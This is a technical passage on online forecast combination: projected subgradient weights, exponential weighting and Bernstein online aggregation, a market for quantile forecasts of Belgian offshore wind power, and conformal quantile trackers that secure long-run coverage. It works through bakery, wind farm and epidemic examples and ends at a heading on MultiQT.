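Subgradient steps can also decide how much to trust each of several forecasters. If n forecasters report the quantiles q₁, …, qₙ at the same level τ, the combined forecast is

q = w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such weight vectors is the simplex. For three forecasters it is a triangle. Each corner gives one forecaster all the weight, and the centre gives everyone a third.

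This is a linear quantile regression with the forecasts as explanatory variables, no intercept, and restricted coefficients. A linear program can fit the weights to past data, but the methods below update them after each new outcome.

### Averaging quantiles and averaging probabilities

Suppose one forecaster thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 70 loaves, and another thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 110. Averaging their quantiles with equal weights gives a uniform distribution from 70 to 90, a range that both forecasters rule out, and a central 80% interval from 72 to 88. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives each original range a probability of one half, and the central 80% interval runs from 54 to 106.

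Averaging quantiles tends to give a narrower distribution than averaging probabilities, a result that Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, credits to Lichtendahl and colleagues. The narrower distribution makes sense if the forecasters disagree because each has slightly misjudged the same quantity, but less sense if they disagree about whether an event, such as a street festival, will take place.

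Averaging quantiles makes the weights easier to learn, because the combined quantile is linear in the weights, whereas the quantile of averaged probabilities is not. In the example, raising the second forecaster's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 moves the 0.9-quantile of the averaged probabilities from 69 to 97 loaves, with a jump from 70 to 90 at a weight of 0.1. The pinball loss is then not convex in the weights, so a method that moves downhill can get stuck.

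### The subgradient in the weights

Let g be a subgradient of the pinball loss in the combined forecast q, so g is −τ if the outcome is above q and 1 − τ if it is below. For any other weights v, the subgradient inequality gives

loss with v ≥ loss with w + g × (v₁q₁ + … + vₙqₙ − q).

The last term equals the sum of gqᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) over all forecasters. The vector (gq₁, …, gqₙ), which multiplies each forecast by the same g as before, is therefore a subgradient with respect to the weights.

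Suppose three forecasters put the 0.9-quantile of a wind farm's output at 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 of its capacity, and the weights start out equal. The combined forecast is 0.533. If the outcome is 0.60, the error is 0.067 and the loss is 0.06. A step with η = 0.1 then works as follows:

1. The outcome is above the forecast, so g = −0.9 and the subgradient is (−0.36, −0.45, −0.63).
2. Subtracting 0.1 times the subgradient gives the weights (0.369, 0.378, 0.396), which sum to 1.144.
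3. Projection replaces them with the nearest point of the simplex. Here it subtracts 0.048 from each weight, which leaves (0.321, 0.330, 0.348).

With the new weights, the same three forecasts would combine to 0.538 instead of 0.533. The weight on the highest forecast increased because the combined forecast was too low.

If subtracting the same amount from every weight would make some of them negative, projection sets those weights to zero and spreads the correction equally over the rest. For example, (0.02, 0.60, 0.50) becomes (0, 0.55, 0.45). A forecaster's weight can therefore fall to zero and become positive again later.

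Projection also cancels anything that all forecasts have in common. Adding 0.2 to every forecast and to the outcome changes each entry of the subgradient by the same amount, which projection then removes. The change in each weight therefore depends on how far its forecast is from the average forecast. If all the forecasts are equal, the weights don't change, however wrong the forecasts are.

If the forecasts were in megawatts for a 100 MW farm, however, the subgradient would be 100 times as large, and a step size of 0.1 would put nearly all the weight on one forecaster. Vitali and Pinson avoid this by rescaling all forecasts and outcomes to lie between 0 and 1, using limits fixed in advance.

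### A tie in the combined forecast

If the outcome had equaled the combined forecast, g could have been any number from −0.9 to 0.1. The table shows what the equal weights would become under four of the conventions described earlier.

| Value of g at the tie | New weights | Next combination of the same forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 (tie counts as above) | 0.321, 0.330, 0.348 | 0.5375 |
| −0.4 (PyTorch's `maximum`) | 0.328, 0.332, 0.340 | 0.5352 |
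| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5333 |
| 0.1 (tie counts as below) | 0.335, 0.334, 0.332 | 0.5329 |

The third forecaster's weight differs by 0.017 between the two extremes. For any forecaster, this difference is η times the distance between that forecaster's quantile and the plain average of the quantiles, as long as no weight reaches zero.

Wind power has atoms at zero and at full capacity, where the combined forecast can exactly equal the outcome. The convention for the subgradient at these ties matters only for forecasters whose current weight is zero. A weighted average of non-negative forecasts is zero only if every forecaster with a positive weight reports zero. If all the forecasters report zero, the subgradient is zero under any convention. If they all report full capacity, the step is the same for every weight, and projection cancels it. An atom in the middle of the range, such as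 a cap on output imposed by the grid operator, could still cause trouble, but a weighted average of different forecasts will seldom equal it exactly.

### Regret against the best fixed weights

No method can guarantee a low loss, because if all the forecasters are bad, every average of their forecasts is bad too. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) gives this as the reason for minimising regret. Regret is measured here against the best fixed weights in hindsight.

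The bound for a single quantile carries over with vectors in place of numbers. The only new ingredient is the projection, which never increases the distance to any point of the simplex. Over T outcomes this gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best fixed weights and G is the greatest length of a subgradient. Starting from equal weights, D is at most √(1 − 1/n), the distance to a corner. If forecasts lie between 0 and 1, one can subtract ½ from each of them without changing any step, so it is enough to take G = max(τ, 1 − τ)√n/2. The best constant step size then gives

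regret ≤ ½ max(τ, 1 − τ) √((n − 1)T).

The average regret per outcome shrinks like 1/√T. As with a single quantile, a constant step size leaves the weights fluctuating.

### Exponential weighting and the gradient trick

Exponential weighting, also known as Hedge, multiplies each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × that forecaster's loss) and then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the wind farm example, the three forecasters' own losses are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.01. With η = 1, equal weights become 0.305, 0.334 and 0.361. Hedge-QL, which Kim and colleagues compared with their omniprediction method, is based on this rule.

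The proof follows the sum S of exp(−η × cumulative loss) over all forecasters. S starts at n, and it can never be smaller than the best forecaster's own term. Each outcome multiplies S by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). An inequality due to Hoeffding shows that this factor is at most exp(−η × weighted average loss + η²M²/8), where M is the range of the losses. Taking logarithms and comparing the two limits on S gives

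total weighted average loss − loss of the best forecaster ≤ ln n/η + ηM²T/8.

Because the pinball loss is convex, the combined forecast's loss is at most the weighted average of the individual losses, so the bound also applies to the combined forecast. With the best η, the bound is M√(T ln n/2).

Exponential weighting is compared with the best single forecaster, which can be much worse than the best weighted average. Suppose demand is always 100 loaves, and forecasters A and B always give medians of 96 and 112. With weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, the combined forecast is exactly right. But A's loss is 2 and B's is 6, so exponential weighting moves all the weight to A and ends up with a loss of 2 every day.

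The gradient trick fixes this by replacing each forecaster's loss with the linear quantity gqᵢ. By the subgradient inequality, the combined forecast's regret against any fixed weights v is at most the sum over time of

(w₁gq₁ + … + wₙgqₙ) − (v₁gq₁ + … + vₙgqₙ).

This sum is linear in v, so it is largest at a corner of the simplex, where v puts all the weight on one forecaster. A method that does nearly as well as the best single forecaster on the linear losses therefore does nearly as well as the best weighted average on the pinball loss. In the example, B now gains weight whenever the combined forecast is below 100 and loses weight whenever it is above 100, so the weights hover around 0.75 and 0.25.

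If forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the linear losses have a range of at most max(τ, 1 − τ), so the earlier bound applies with M = max(τ, 1 − τ). The table compares the two guarantees on average regret per outcome at level 0.9 after 3,000 outcomes.

| Forecasters | Projected subgradient steps | Exponential weighting with the gradient trick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
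| 100 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

Exponential weighting has the better guarantee when the number of forecasters, n, is large, because its bound grows with √(ln n) instead of √n. But both guarantees are weak on records of realistic length. In Vitali and Pinson's wind power test with nine forecasters, the average loss at level 0.9 was only about 0.017 of capacity, so a guarantee that the average loss will be within 0.017 of that of the best weights is of little use.

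Faster rates need a loss with more curvature. *AdaWeather* (2026) notes that for such losses, the regret against the best of n forecasters can stay at order ln n however long the record is, whereas for losses that are merely convex it grows like √(T ln n) over T rounds. Its method combines whole distributions of weather forecasts under the CRPS, and its regret against the best fixed weighted average grows like the logarithm of T.

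### Bernstein online aggregation

Exponential weighting needs a step size, and a bad choice can make it worse than equal weights. Bernstein online aggregation, or BOA, sets its own step sizes. Wintenberger (2014), in *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, introduced it. In its basic form, BOA takes each forecaster's loss minus the combination's loss, d, and multiplies that forecaster's weight by

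exp(−ηd(1 + ηd)).

The extra term ηd makes the weights more stable by penalising forecasters whose losses differ a lot from the combination's, in either direction. Suppose η = 1 and a forecaster's loss is alternately 0.2 above and 0.2 below the combination's. Under plain exponential weighting, these differences cancel. Under BOA, the forecaster loses about 8% of its weight every two rounds relative to one whose loss always matches the combination's.

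The full version gives each forecaster its own step size, roughly √(ln n / sum of past d²), with an upper limit based on the largest d so far. Forecasters whose losses have stayed close to the combination's therefore keep larger step sizes than those with erratic losses. With the gradient trick, d is computed from the linear losses gqᵢ.

For losses with enough curvature, Wintenberger proved that the average of BOA's successive combinations has an excess loss of order (ln n)/T relative to the best single forecaster, with high probability. Plain exponential weighting achieves this rate only on average over possible data sets. Choosing the step sizes automatically adds only a small factor, of order ln ln T.

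The pinball loss has no curvature, but the expected loss is curved wherever the outcome has a positive density. Berrisch and Ziel (2021) use this curvature in *CRPS Learning* to extend the fast rate to quantile forecasts. Their result requires the outcome's density, given the past, to stay above some positive constant wherever it is not zero, so the outcome must be bounded at each step. The rate against the best weighted average is slower, √(ln n/T), but it holds under much milder conditions.

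### Separate weights at each level

One forecaster may be better in the middle of the distribution and another in the tails. Browell and colleagues found that, in their Swedish wind power forecasts, boosted trees did better at middle levels and an additive model (a sum of smooth curves) did better towards the extremes. They therefore used cross-validation to choose a separate weight for each level in each region.

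Berrisch and Ziel applied the same idea online in a method called CRPS learning. Because the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels, they can run BOA separately at each level of a grid such as 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99. The best separate weights in hindsight never give a higher CRPS than the best weights that are constant across levels, and they give a lower one unless constant weights are already best at every level.

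The first simulation shows how much the best weights can vary across quantile levels. The outcome is standard normal, and the two forecasters always report normal distributions with means −1 and 3 and variances 1 and 4. The combined quantile is exactly right when the first forecaster's weight is 0.40 at level 0.01, 0.75 at the median and 0.84 at level 0.99.

Learning separate weights for each quantile level makes them noisier, so Berrisch and Ziel smooth the weights across neighbouring levels after each update. They choose the smoothing strength that has had the lowest loss so far. Very strong smoothing makes the weights the same at every level. In the simulation, separate weights beat constant ones once there were enough outcomes, and smoothed weights beat unsmoothed ones after 32, 128 and 512 outcomes. BOA also came closer to the best attainable loss than exponential weighting with the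 gradient trick.

When the best weights drift, old losses become misleading. A forgetting factor shrinks the accumulated regret a little at every step, so recent outcomes count for more. In a second simulation with drifting weights, forgetting and smoothing together lowered the average CRPS by just under 1%, from 0.2956 to 0.2930. But the long-run guarantees no longer hold when the forgetting factor is constant.

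Using separate weights at each level can also make the combined quantiles cross, even if no forecaster's own quantiles do. Suppose A's median is 100 loaves and A's 0.6-quantile is 102, while B's are 80 and 83. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B at the median, the combined median is 98. With equal weights at level 0.6, the combined 0.6-quantile is 92.5, which is below the median. Using the same weights at every level cannot cause crossing, because it averages quantiles that are already in order.

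Crossing can be very common. In *Multivariate Probabilistic CRPS Learning with an Application to Day-Ahead Electricity Prices*, Berrisch and Ziel (2023) combined forecasts for each of the 24 hours at 99 quantile levels. Without smoothing, the quantiles crossed in at least one hour on every one of the 554 test days. Their best method, which used smoothing, still had crossings on 67 days. They recommend sorting the combined quantiles.

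### A market for quantile forecasts

In the market that Vitali and Pinson propose, the operator starts with equal weights for all sellers and updates the weights by projected subgradient steps. Once the outcome is known, the client who bought the combined forecast pays an amount agreed in advance, and the operator divides it among the sellers.

A day-ahead forecast covers many lead times, so each session brings many outcomes at once. The operator divides the lead times into small batches, averages the subgradients within each batch, and updates the weights with one projected step per batch. Averaging makes the steps less noisy.

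Each level has its own weights, so the combined quantiles may cross. The operator sorts them before delivery and also uses the sorted values in the updates, which can reverse the direction of a step. In the crossing example, the combined median is 98 before sorting and 92.5 after it. If demand is 95, the unsorted median is too high but the sorted one is too low, so the update shifts weight toward the higher forecaster. The step then no longer follows a subgradient of that level's loss, so the regret bound does not apply to it. Vitali and Pinson do not prove a regret bound for their method. How often sorting reverses a step probably depends on how close together the levels are.

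**Missing forecasts.** Sellers sometimes fail to submit forecasts. Some sellers are better substitutes for a missing seller than others, so the operator learns a correction matrix rather than simply rescaling the remaining weights. Each entry is the amount by which to change one seller's weight when another seller is absent.

Suppose the sellers' weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first seller is missing. Without correction, the other two weights are 0.3 and 0.2, and projection raises both by 0.25, to 0.55 and 0.45. If the operator has learned to add 0.2 to the second seller's weight and subtract 0.1 from the third's in this situation, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1 before projection and 0.7 and 0.3 after it.

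If the outcome is higher than every available forecast, the subgradient steps keep pointing towards the seller with the highest forecast, even when that seller already has all the weight. Adding these steps to the matrix would accumulate corrections that are impossible for weights in the simplex. The operator therefore records in the matrix only the change in the weights that remains after projection.

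In simulations at level 0.1 with three sellers and true weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the correction method worked well as long as no more than half of the forecasts were missing. With half missing, its average errors in the three weights were −0.005, 0.023 and −0.018, compared with 0.098, −0.127 and 0.029 from replacing each missing forecast with the seller's last one. With 90% missing, the correction method performed poorly. Its errors for the first two weights were 0.159 and −0.170, larger than those from replacing missing forecasts with an average.

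**Paying the sellers.** Each seller gets a score, which is 1 minus the pinball loss divided by max(τ, 1 − τ). If m sellers take part, a seller's share of the payment is

(1 + own score − average score of the others) / m.

In the wind farm example, the forecasts of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 have scores of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.989. The sellers would receive £28.52, £33.52 and £37.96 out of £100. In the experiments, 30% of the payment followed this rule and 70% used a running average of past scores, to reward sellers who are reliable over time. An absent seller receives nothing, and its running average falls.

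The shares are never negative and add up to one. A seller who cares only about expected income, and whose forecast does not depend on the others', does best by reporting the true quantile, because the share rises as the seller's own pinball loss falls. But sellers are paid for accuracy rather than for improving the combination. In the test on real data, one seller received large weights but ranked eighth of nine in total pay, while another had low weights at two of the three levels and earned almost as much as the best. A rule that paid sellers for their contribution to the combination would lose at least one of this rule's other properties.

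The rule also gives sellers little reason to improve. All scores were close to 1, so the highest and lowest monthly payments differed by only 1 to 3%.

**The Belgian offshore test.** The sellers were nine models, built from three weather forecasts and three machine learning methods and trained on data from 2024. They forecast the output of Belgium's offshore wind farms, which have a capacity of 2,262 MW, one day ahead. Vitali and Pinson chose the step size and batch size using data from January and February 2025, then tested the market on the remaining ten months of the year. The table lists average pinball losses in MW. Its first row gives the loss of the best single model at each quantile level, chosen in hindsight.

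| Forecast | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 36.19 | 82.38 | 41.05 |
| Combination, none missing | 34.15 | 77.93 | 37.38 |
| Combination, 5% missing | 34.21 | 78.20 | 37.61 |
| Combination, 25% missing | 34.48 | 79.18 | 38.49 |
| Combination, 50% missing | 35.17 | 81.06 | 39.97 |
| Combination, 75% missing | 36.65 | 85.89 | 43.11 |
| Combination, 90% missing | 38.16 | 90.37 | 46.07 |

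With all forecasts available, the combination's loss was 5 to 9% lower than that of the best single model. It was still lower with half of the forecasts missing, but not with 75% missing. The comparison favors the best single model, since its forecasts are never missing and nobody could have known in advance which model would be best. However, the test removed forecasts independently and at random. In practice, a failed weather feed could remove three of the nine sellers at once, and those would be the three most similar ones.

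The weights followed changes in the sellers' performance. A neural network using German weather forecasts started with a small weight but had the largest weight at the median in July and August. The results do not include an equal-weight average of the nine models, so they do not show how much of the gain came from learning the weights rather than from averaging alone.

### Equal or learned weights

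Equal weights minimize the expected loss if swapping the forecasters around would not change the joint distribution of forecasts and outcome. Permuting the weights then leaves the expected loss unchanged. Averaging any weights over all permutations gives equal weights, and because the loss is convex, this average cannot have a higher expected loss than the original weights. For averaged probabilities under the CRPS and related scores, Krüger gives a weaker sufficient condition, which is that the forecasters are equally good on average and every pair disagrees by the same amount on average.

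Real forecasters differ, so unequal weights would usually be better. But learning those weights introduces errors, and the gain has to exceed them. Berrisch and Ziel's two applications include the equal-weight average, which the Belgian test lacks.

The first application covers daily prices of European carbon emission allowances from 2013 to 2020, with five models and 1,841 forecasts. Four of the five models were clearly worse than their equal-weight average. The differences in CRPS from that average, multiplied by 10,000, are listed below, and negative numbers mean an improvement.

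| Method | Difference from equal weights |
|---|---|
| Best single model | −0.04 |
| BOA, constant weights | −0.12 |
| BOA, separate weights | −0.17 |
| BOA, separate weights with smoothing | −0.18 |
| Exponential weighting with gradient trick and smoothing | −0.11 |
| Quantile regression, weights in the simplex | −0.02 |
| Quantile regression, unrestricted weights | 3.48 |

Unrestricted quantile regression was far worse than equal weights. It fitted five coefficients at each of 99 levels to only the latest 30 days of data, which gave it almost no information about the extreme levels. Restricting the weights to the simplex removed nearly all of this disadvantage. Smoothed BOA beat equal weights with a p-value of 0.039, which is modest evidence given how many variants the paper's table compares.

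The 2023 application used eight neural networks that forecast German electricity prices. Four assumed normal distributions and four assumed a more flexible family. The second column below leaves out the latter four.

| Method | CRPS, all eight models | CRPS, four normal models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1.374 | 1.414 |
| Equal weights | 1.295 | 1.348 |
| Exponential weighting, constant weights, untuned | 1.319 | 1.351 |
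| BOA, separate weights, untuned | 1.294 | 1.349 |
| BOA with smoothing and forgetting, best tuning | 1.285 | 1.339 |

Equal weights beat untuned exponential weighting in both columns, and with the four normal models they also narrowly beat untuned BOA. Tuned BOA was significantly better than equal weights in both cases, and most of its gain came from forgetting. With all eight models, equal weights reduced the CRPS by about 6% from that of the best single model, and the best learned weights reduced it by another 0.8%. Further tuning parameters did not help. If the Belgian wind models behave similarly, an equal-weight average would have achieved much of the combination's lead.

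Browell and colleagues' combination had a lower loss than both of its component models in all four Swedish regions, but they did not compare it with equal weights either. They also found that combining their own second-placed entry with the winning one would have scored 44.4, against 44.9 for the winner alone. Most of that improvement came from one of the six tasks.

Epidemic forecasters, who often have short records and changing groups of participants, tend to keep their combinations simple. According to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, the US influenza programme FluSight uses the unweighted median of the submitted quantiles, which a single extreme forecast cannot distort. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also uses the median as its main ensemble, alongside a version with weights inversely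 proportional to each model's average weighted interval score over its last six evaluated forecasts. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* cites US evidence that weights of this kind beat unweighted combinations in some periods.

Performance weights can also improve a combined forecast on one measure and worsen it on another. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* compared performance weights with equal weights, averaging probabilities in both cases. The performance weights scored slightly better on the study's measure of accuracy but worse on its measure of precision, at 2.02 against 1.59 for equal weights (lower is better).

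One can also use past data to choose how far to depart from equal weights. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) describes weights that depend on past scores through a single parameter, whose value is set by a search over recent data. A value of zero gives equal weights. Berrisch and Ziel's software can similarly mix the learned weights with equal ones in a chosen proportion. Equal weights are the sensible starting point when the record is short and the forecasters are of similar quality. Learning is more promising when there are thousands of outcomes, when some forecasters are clearly better at certain quantile levels, or when their relative quality changes over time.

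### Errors that no weights can correct

A combined forecast with weights in the simplex lies between the lowest and the highest individual forecast. If every individual forecast is too low, the combined forecast is also too low, whatever the weights.

The combination can also be biased when every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, and each of two forecasters knows a different one. Each correctly reports the 0.9-quantile as the known variable plus 1.28, and so has a coverage of exactly 90%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is half the outcome plus 1.28, and the outcome is at or below it 96.5% of the time.

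The reason is that each forecaster allows for uncertainty that the other could partly remove, and averaging their quantiles keeps the full allowance. Krüger proves a related result for whole distributions. Under mild conditions, if forecasters judge their own accuracy correctly on average, averaging their quantiles gives a distribution that is too wide, and averaging their probabilities gives one that is at least as wide.

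Equal weights are still best in this example, by the symmetry argument. They reduce the expected pinball loss from 0.176 for either forecaster alone to 0.138. Subtracting a constant 0.375 from the combined forecast would restore the coverage to 90% and reduce the loss further, to 0.124. But projection onto the simplex rules out such a shift, so it requires a separate correction.

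## Long-run coverage from subgradient steps

A constant shift can restore the coverage of a biased combination, but somebody has to know how large the shift should be. Subgradient steps can learn it. The published forecast becomes

qₜ = bₜ + θₜ,

where bₜ is the base forecast, from one forecaster or a weighted average of several, and θₜ is a correction that starts at zero. After each outcome, the familiar rule raises θ by ητ if the outcome is above qₜ and lowers it by η(1 − τ) otherwise.

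Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) call this method the quantile tracker in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*. It brings long-run coverage to τ for any sequence of outcomes, even a dependent or non-random one, as long as the base forecast's errors stay bounded.

### Adding up the updates

Let cₜ be 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 if it is above. Both cases of the rule then fit in one line:

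θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(cₜ − τ).

When these updates are added up over T outcomes, every correction cancels except the first and the last. Dividing by −ηT leaves

coverage − τ = (θ₁ − θ_T₊₁) / (ηT).

The gap between coverage and the level is the net movement of the correction divided by ηT. In the bakery example, which had no base forecast, five days of plain steps with η = 10 moved the 0.9-quantile forecast from 90 to 105 loaves, so the gap is (90 − 105)/(10 × 5) = −0.3. This matches the observed coverage, since demand was at or below the forecast on three of the five days, or 60% instead of 90%.

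The gap must shrink as T grows if the correction cannot wander far. Suppose outcomes lie in [0, 1], there is no base forecast, and the first forecast is also in that range. The forecast rises only when an outcome is above it, so it never rises from 1 or higher. It falls only when an outcome is at or below it, so it never falls from below 0. It can therefore overshoot the range by at most one step, and

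|coverage − τ| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηT).

For η = 0.05 and T = 1,000 the bound is 0.021, so coverage at level 0.9 must be between 87.9% and 92.1%. This holds even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

If the base forecast's errors never exceed R in absolute value, the bound is (R + η)/(ηT). Running the method doesn't require knowing R. The base forecast can also change in any way from day to day, so a forecast combination can keep updating its weights while the correction maintains coverage.

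The guarantee covers only the average over all outcomes. The bakery's forecasts could have 100% coverage on weekdays and 65% on weekends, which averages 90% over the week. A separate correction for weekends would fix this, but its bound would shrink only as weekend days accumulate, so the bound would take longer to become useful.

### Online conformal prediction

The argument comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods for turning any forecast into a set of plausible outcomes. The standard version uses the distances between past outcomes and their forecasts to make the set wide enough to have contained, say, 90% of those outcomes. This works if the order of the data carries no information, but it can fail when the data change over time.

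Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed that assumption. Their method adjusts which quantile of the past errors sets the width. For a 90% set, the quantile level starts at 0.9, rises by 0.9γ after a miss and falls by 0.1γ after a hit, where γ is the step size. If the level goes above 1, the set contains every outcome, so the next step is a hit and the level falls. If it goes below 0, the set is empty, so the next step is a miss and the level rises. The level therefore stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1, and the same sum gives the coverage guarantee.

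With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the guarantee limits the gap between actual and target coverage to 0.18 after 1,000 outcomes and 0.018 after 10,000. The method did better in practice. They forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They plotted four stocks for which a fixed 0.9-quantile had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage on these four varied no more than it would if misses were random, with a 10% chance each day. The method also did well on the other eight.

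Adaptive conformal inference is the quantile tracker applied to the ranks of the errors instead of the errors. Ranks are always bounded, so the method needs no bound on the errors, but it sometimes gives infinitely wide prediction sets. The tracker avoids this by working in the units of the outcome.

Both methods react only after an error. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues added a second model that predicts the next error. They proved that long-run coverage holds however bad that model is, as long as the method also corrects strongly enough for past misses. They tested this on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. During ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times, while the corrected intervals missed three times. The second model was trained on errors in other states, so a plain tracker might not have done as well.

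### Gradient equilibrium and regret

The quantity cₜ − τ is the subgradient of the pinball loss with respect to the forecast, where an outcome equal to the forecast counts as below it. Coverage therefore approaches τ exactly when the average subgradient approaches zero. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, call this condition gradient equilibrium and study it for losses in general. For squared error, it means the average forecast approaches the average outcome.

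Gradient equilibrium allows the forecast to change every day and requires only that the subgradients average to zero in the long run, whereas the earlier optimality condition required them to cancel at a single forecast. For any loss, the gradient descent updates add up to the forecast's total change, so with a constant step size the method reaches equilibrium exactly when the forecast's distance from its start grows more slowly than T. This is guaranteed for the pinball loss even if the outcomes grow, as long as their bound grows more slowly than T.

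Equilibrium does not imply low regret. For example, when demand is always 100 loaves, the earlier 0.9-quantile forecast cycles between 99.9 and 100.8. Nine of the ten forecasts in each cycle are at least 100, so coverage is exactly 90%. But the average loss stays at 0.045 a day, while a constant forecast of 100 has no loss.

Low regret does not imply equilibrium either. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) give a simple example in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*. For the bakery, it amounts to forecasting 100 + 1/√t loaves on day t. Over 10,000 days the average loss is only about 0.002, but every forecast is too high, so coverage is 100%.

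A skilled forecaster can also have low regret despite a large bias. Suppose demand alternates between 50 and 150 loaves, and the forecaster always reports a median 20 loaves above actual demand. The average loss is 10, compared with 25 for the best constant forecast, so regret is negative, but coverage is 100% instead of 50%. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that bounding regret over every stretch of time does not directly solve this problem.

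A stronger form of regret, called linearized regret, does give coverage. Against a fixed forecast v, it is the sum of gₜ(qₜ − v), where gₜ is the subgradient on day t. If coverage is 0.1 too high, the subgradients add up to 0.1T, so lowering v by one loaf adds 0.1T to the sum. A method can keep this sum small for every v only if its coverage approaches τ. In the 1/√t example, linearized regret against 99 loaves is more than 0.1T, even though a constant forecast of 99 would have a much higher loss. Liu and colleagues use this link to build a method without a step size to tune. The bound on its coverage gap shrinks roughly like √(ln T/T), more slowly than the tracker's 1/T.

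### Choosing the step size for coverage

The coverage bound favours large steps, but large steps make the forecast fluctuate. The approximate variance found earlier for constant steps, ητ(1 − τ)/(2f), raises the expected pinball loss by about ητ(1 − τ)/4. For independent outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cost looks like this:

| Step size η | Largest possible coverage gap after 1,000 outcomes | Increase in expected pinball loss at τ = 0.9 |
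|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.201 | 0.25% |
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | at least 25% |

With η = 100, the forecasts would run 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 0, then jump back to 90. Any outcomes above 0 and up to 1 would produce this same cycle, so coverage would be 90% even though the forecasts would not depend on the data. Perdomo and Recht criticize average coverage for this reason in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025).

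Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) suggest setting η to a tenth of the largest error in a recent window. The step size then scales with the units of the outcome, but the bound for constant steps no longer applies directly.

The step size can also shrink over time. If it is proportional to 1/√t and the outcomes are bounded, both the coverage gap and the average regret shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. However, the forecaster then reacts more slowly to changes late in the record.

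Another option is to run several trackers with different step sizes and learn how to mix them. Gibbs and Candès did this for adaptive conformal inference in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their method applies exponential weighting to the trackers' pinball losses, then redistributes a small part of the total weight equally so that no step size is permanently excluded.

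In the gradient equilibrium paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues instead learn the weights from the mixture's loss, using exponential weighting with the gradient trick. They tested this on quantiles of patients' length of stay in a Boston hospital. Single trackers with larger steps closed the coverage gap sooner but had a higher pinball loss. The mixture reached the right coverage faster than many of them and roughly matched the lowest loss among them. The step size for learning the weights made little difference.

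They leave a coverage proof for the mixture to future work. The proof is difficult because changes in the weights also move the forecast, so the simple sum of updates no longer applies. One remedy is to treat the mixture as a base forecast and add a final correction with a fixed step size, since the tracker's guarantee holds for any base forecast with bounded errors.

### Which coverage the guarantee describes

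The subgradient used at a tie changes what the coverage guarantee means, although it did not affect the regret bound. If the update uses 1 − τ at ties, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast approaches τ. If it uses −τ, the share strictly below the forecast approaches τ. If it uses zero, the share below the forecast approaches τ among outcomes that are not ties.

Liu and colleagues choose 1 − τ at ties because their prediction intervals include their endpoints. The quantile corollary in the gradient equilibrium paper uses −τ at ties, so its result should be about outcomes strictly below the forecast, but the paper states it for outcomes at or below the forecast.

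The difference is large for the cake that nobody orders on 60% of days. Take τ = 0.5, a small step size, a first forecast of zero and independent days:

- If ties count as below, a forecast at or just above zero has 60% coverage, which is too much. The tracker compensates by forecasting a negative number of cakes on one day in six. Coverage is then 50%.
- If ties count as above, the forecast never goes below zero. It is strictly above zero on five days in six, and 50% of outcomes are strictly below it. But 60% are at or below it.

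Replacing the negative forecasts with zero would make sense for the bakery, but it would raise coverage in the first case to 60% as well, which is the coverage of the true median.

### Why separate corrections cross

Running a separate tracker at each level gives each one the right coverage, but the forecast for a higher level can fall below the forecast for a lower one. Suppose the bakery's forecasts at levels 0.5 and 0.6 are 100 and 102 loaves, demand is 101, and η = 10. The median forecast was too low, so it rises by 5 to 105, while the 0.6-quantile forecast was high enough and falls by 4 to 98.

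Such crossings are common. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, ran separate trackers on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths at 23 levels. On average, at least two quantiles crossed in 87% of weeks.

Sorting the forecasts before publication restores their order but can ruin their coverage. Each tracker still updates from its own unsorted forecast, so the guarantee does not apply to the published forecasts. Isotonic regression, which here replaces forecasts in the wrong order with their average, has the same problem. Projected steps, which average the forecasts and then continue from the averages, can also ruin coverage. Ding and colleagues prove that all three methods can fail at every step size. *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) also describes projected steps as a way to keep quantiles in order, but it analyses their regret against a moving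 target, which does not establish their coverage.

If demand stays at 101 every day in the bakery example, all the methods settle into repeating patterns with these coverages:

| Method | Coverage at level 0.5 | Coverage at level 0.6 | Always in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trackers | 50% | 60% | no |
| Separate trackers, then sorting | 30% | 80% | yes |
| Separate trackers, then averaging | 50% | 80% | yes |
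| Projected steps | 43% | 67% | yes |
| MultiQT | 50% | 60% | yes |

### How MultiQT keeps order and coverage

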